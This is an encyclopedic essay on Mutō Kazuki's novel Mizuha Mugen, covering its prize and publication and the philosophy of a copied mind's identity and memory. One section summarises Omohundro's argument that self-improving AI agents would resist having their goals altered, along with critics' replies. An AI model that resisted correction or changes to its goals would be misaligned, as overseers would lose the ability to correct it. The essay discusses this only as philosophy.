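# Mizuha Mugen, Mutō Kazuki's novel about a human mind copied into a space probe

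## The book, its prize and its reception in Japan

*Mizuha Mugen* (みずは無間) is a Japanese science fiction novel by Mutō Kazuki (六冬和生). The Tokyo publisher Hayakawa brought it out in November 2013, after it won the grand prize in the newly restarted Hayakawa SF Contest, the company's competition for unpublished science fiction. The main character is a copy of the mind of a man named Tōru (雨野透, probably read Amano Tōru). The copy runs a planetary exploration probe that wanders the galaxy over an immense span of time. Tōru left a girlfriend, Mizuha, on Earth. According to the summary in the National Diet Library's entry for the first edition, 六冬 (2013), *みずは無間*, she appears to him somewhere between dream and memory, and he looks for a way to escape her. According to the entry for the paperback, 六冬 (2015), *みずは無間*, his memories of her also endanger the universe.

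Mutō was born in 1970. The characters of the name can be read in more than one way, and it is also romanized as "Rokutō Kazuo", but the National Diet Library, Japan's national library, gives Mutō Kazuki. Several prefectural libraries also file the book under "Mutō".

The title joins the woman's name to a Buddhist term. *Mugen* (無間) means "without interval" and is the Japanese name of Avīci, the lowest of the hot hells in Buddhist cosmology, where the torment never pauses. The word sounds exactly like another *mugen* (無限), "infinite", so a listener could take the title as "Infinite Mizuha" as easily as "Mizuha Without Respite". A third *mugen* (夢幻) means "dreams and phantoms", which would also suit a woman who comes back as something between a dream and a memory, though whether Mutō intended this meaning is a guess. 無間 can also be read *muken*, which would lose the pun, but the first edition's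 cover gives the reading as "MIZUHA MUGEN".

That edition has 332 pages and belongs to the Hayakawa SF Series J Collection, a line of new Japanese science fiction. The paperback followed in October 2015 as number 1207 in Hayakawa Bunko JA, the publisher's pocket series for Japanese authors. It has 349 pages and cost 800 yen.

Mutō's "first" grand prize was the first in a new series of a much older contest. Hayakawa started the contest in 1962 for short stories and novelettes in its *SF Magazine*, and ran it 18 times before stopping in 1992. Writers who entered it early in their careers included Komatsu Sakyō, Mitsuse Ryū, Tsutsui Yasutaka and Kanbayashi Chōhei, who all became major names in Japanese science fiction. When Hayakawa revived the contest in 2013, it asked for novels and novellas instead and restarted the numbering from one.

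Ransom (2012) reported in *SF Novel Contest Judged by Kojima, Azuma, Kanbayashi Announced* that the new rules required entries to be previously unpublished, written in Japanese by the person submitting them, and between 100 and 800 manuscript pages long. At 400 characters a page, that is 40,000 to 320,000 characters. Submissions closed at the end of March 2013, and the decision was due that September. The winner would receive a medal and one million yen (then about $12,700), and have the work published as a separate volume.

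Hayakawa also hoped to reach readers abroad. It promised the winner e-book editions in English and Chinese, along with help arranging adaptations into other media. It is unclear whether either translation of *Mizuha Mugen* appeared.

The judges announced at the launch came from well beyond the publisher's circle. Ransom listed Kojima Hideo, creator of the *Metal Gear Solid* video games; Azuma Hiroki, a critic best known in English for *Otaku: Japan's Database Animals*; and Kanbayashi, author of the *Yukikaze* novels, who had himself emerged from the old contest. This was the panel planned in August 2012, more than a year before the decision was due, and it may have changed before the judges chose Mutō's manuscript.

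Members of Japan's annual science fiction convention vote on the Seiun Awards, so these awards are a better measure of how readers received a published book than a jury prize for a manuscript. *Mizuha Mugen* did not win the 2014 award for best Japanese long story, which covered books from 2013. Anime News Network (2014) reported that it went to Ogawa Issui, a previous winner, for *Kororogidake kara Mokusei Toroya e* ("From Mount Kororogi to the Jupiter Trojans"). Because only one book wins each year, the loss is weak evidence of a cool reception. The national catalogue lists the novel's first edition in at least ten prefectural and city libraries, from Hokkaidō in the north to Kōchi on the island of Shikoku, but librarians may have bought it as much because of the prize as because of demand from readers.

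Mutō's later novels include *Chikyū ga sabishii sono riyū* (地球が寂しいその理由, roughly "The Reason the Earth Is Lonely") and *Matsumotojō, tatsu* (松本城、起つ, "Matsumoto Castle Rises").

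## How the copied mind changes, and why Mizuha stays with it

Tōru makes a choice in order to escape Mizuha, but neither catalogue summary describes that choice or explains how one man's memories could endanger a universe. It is also unclear whether his choice causes the crisis or the crisis forces him to make it.

The entry for 六冬's first edition uses the word *tensha* (転写), "transcription" or "transfer", for what happens to Tōru's personality. Biologists use the same word for the copying of DNA into RNA, which leaves the DNA in place. The word therefore leaves open the possibility that the human Tōru carried on with his life on Earth, and that only the copy left Mizuha behind by going into space.

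In the entry for Mutō's paperback, the memory of Mizuha brings on the crisis, and nothing in the sentence describing it suggests that Tōru means any harm.

### What the copy inherits

Uploading means copying a person's mind into a machine that then runs it. The British philosopher Derek Parfit considered a similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A machine on Earth scans a traveller's body and brain, destroys them, and sends the information to Mars, where a second machine builds an exact replica out of new matter. Parfit then supposes that a newer scanner leaves the traveller alive. He can talk to his replica on Mars, but he learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will die within days. The replica tries to console the traveller by saying that it loves his wife, will help to raise his children, and will finish the book he is writing.

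The replica has all the traveller's memories and wishes, but there are now two people, and the traveller cannot be identical to both. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a pair of psychological relations rather than identity. These relations can hold between one earlier person and two later ones.

The first relation, which he called connectedness, consists of direct links between a mind at one time and a mind at another, such as a memory of an experience, an intention that somebody later acts on, or a desire that persists. Connectedness comes in degrees, and it is strong if the number of links from one day to the next is at least half the number in almost any actual person's life. The second relation, continuity, consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A woman of eighty may remember almost nothing of being six, yet she is continuous with that child because each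 day of her life was strongly connected to the next.

On the day of the copying, then, the probe's mind would have about as many links to the man on Earth as he has to himself the day before. After ages in space, it could still be continuous with him while sharing hardly any of his memories or wishes. Mizuha is evidently one link that lasts, and if most of the others have gone, she may be much of what still ties the copy to the man. That would give the copy a reason to hold on to her as well as a reason to run.

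The copy has never met Mizuha, though. It has what Parfit, borrowing a term from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker, calls "quasi-memories" of her. A person quasi-remembers an experience if he seems to remember it, somebody did have it, and the apparent memory depends on that experience in the right kind of way. An ordinary memory is a quasi-memory of one's own experience. The copy can therefore quasi-remember a relationship accurately without having been in it, and any affection or guilt would feel the same as if it had been. Whether the copy owes Mizuha anything is harder to settle, since it never made or broke a promise to her.

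### Whether he would edit her out

Unlike a person, a mind that runs on a machine might in principle be able to escape the memory by deleting it. This would be a form of self-modification, in which a mind deliberately changes its own hardware, software or memory. It is unclear from the summaries whether Tōru tries this, or whether he would want to.

Parfit discussed a human version of the problem. A young Russian nobleman in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind, and he asks her to think of the man who has lost these ideals as someone else.

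The American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) that self-improving machines would tend to behave in the same way. One of his examples is an agent that loves books. It would resist being altered to enjoy burning them, because its future self would then destroy what its present self values.

Suppose an agent is choosing between two successors that differ only in their goals. The first has the agent's present goals and the second has different ones, and each picks the plan it expects to serve its own goals best. Judged by the agent's present goals, the second successor's plan can at most tie with the first's, and it will usually do worse. The agent therefore has nothing to gain by changing its goals, and often has a lot to lose.

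Omohundro allowed for exceptions. An agent might change its goals if storing them used up resources it badly needed. It might add a desire for revenge and let its enemies see it, to deter them from attacking. And if an agent's goals were partly about its own goals, it might want to rewrite them.

This last exception comes close to Tōru, who wants to change the contents of his own mind. Suppose that he is still attached to Mizuha but wishes he were not. "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, describes people in this state, using the example of an addict who wants a drug but also wants that craving not to move him to act. Omohundro's argument cannot settle which of two such desires is the person's real goal, and Tōru himself may not know. If his real goal is the attachment, he should protect it from tampering, but if it is to be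 free of her, he should remove the attachment and make sure it never grows back.

Omohundro expected a self-improving system to deal with this by working out its goals and writing them down as a utility function (a rule that scores every outcome). That is reasonable for a program designed around a goal, but much less so for a copied brain. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom pointed out in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008) that engineers could emulate a brain without understanding the whole of it, if they had a detailed enough record of its parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. Such a copy could work even if nobody, including the copy, knew where in the record its love for a particular woman was.

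It would also be hard to know what else a deletion would remove. In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville took out parts of both temporal lobes of Henry Molaison, a young American with severe epilepsy. The operation reduced his seizures but left him unable to form lasting new memories of events, which Scoville had not foreseen. Unlike Molaison, a copied mind could save a backup and test the edit on a duplicate first. But if the edited duplicate reported that it felt much better without Mizuha, the unedited Tōru would still have to decide how far to trust it.

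In "Fully Autonomous AI" (2020), the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig gave a more general reply to the claim that an agent cannot rationally change its final goal because the change would be bad for that goal. He answered that this claim treats a goal as fixed and separate from the agent's understanding of the world. An agent can only frame a goal in terms of what it understands. As it learns, it may find that the old goal no longer makes sense in its original form, and may revise it for that reason.

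Tōru's wish to escape is a good candidate for this kind of revision. A man on Earth can get away from a girlfriend by moving out, or perhaps by moving to another city. The probe is already farther from Mizuha than any man on Earth could get, and if she had an ordinary lifespan she died long ago, yet she still appears. If Tōru still wants to escape, he has to want distance from a part of his own mind. That is a different goal, and he could arrive at it without any error in his reasoning.

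Omohundro's argument still holds against Totschnig's reply where a goal is clear and stays clear. The book-loving agent still has every reason to refuse the edit that would make it a book burner. But the argument probably lets us predict much less about a copied human than it seems to.

### Drift or attachment

The crisis has two obvious explanations. One is value drift, a gradual change in what a mind wants as it learns, copies itself or alters itself. On this reading, Tōru slowly stops caring about things a human would protect, and his indifference endangers the universe. On the other, his old attachment survives every change and keeps steering him, even when he tries to get rid of it.

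The summaries point to attachment as the cause of the crisis. The paperback's summary attributes it to his memories of one particular woman, and in the first edition's, he still has to escape her after an immense stretch of time. If drift alone caused the crisis, she would not need to be involved. But this is only modest evidence, because anyone selling the novel in a sentence or two would naturally mention the girlfriend and the end of the universe close together.

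Both readings could also be true. A man on Earth who thinks too much about an old girlfriend also has a job, friends, meals and perhaps, in time, somebody new. The copy in the probe loses nearly all of this on the first day. His memory of Mizuha could take up more and more of his mind without changing, because so little else is left to occupy it. That unchanged memory would then have caused a large drift in what he cares about overall.

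The memory of Mizuha may have changed too. According to the first edition's summary, she appears in Tōru's consciousness in what could be either a dream or a memory, which would be odd if his mind were simply playing back a recording. Human memories can change with retelling. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett reported in *Remembering* (1932) that when people repeatedly retold an unfamiliar Native American story from memory, they shortened it and replaced strange details with familiar ones. If the copy remembers as people do, it has been retelling Mizuha to itself for ages with no way to check the result against the real woman, so the Mizuha it cannot get away from may now be largely its own invention.
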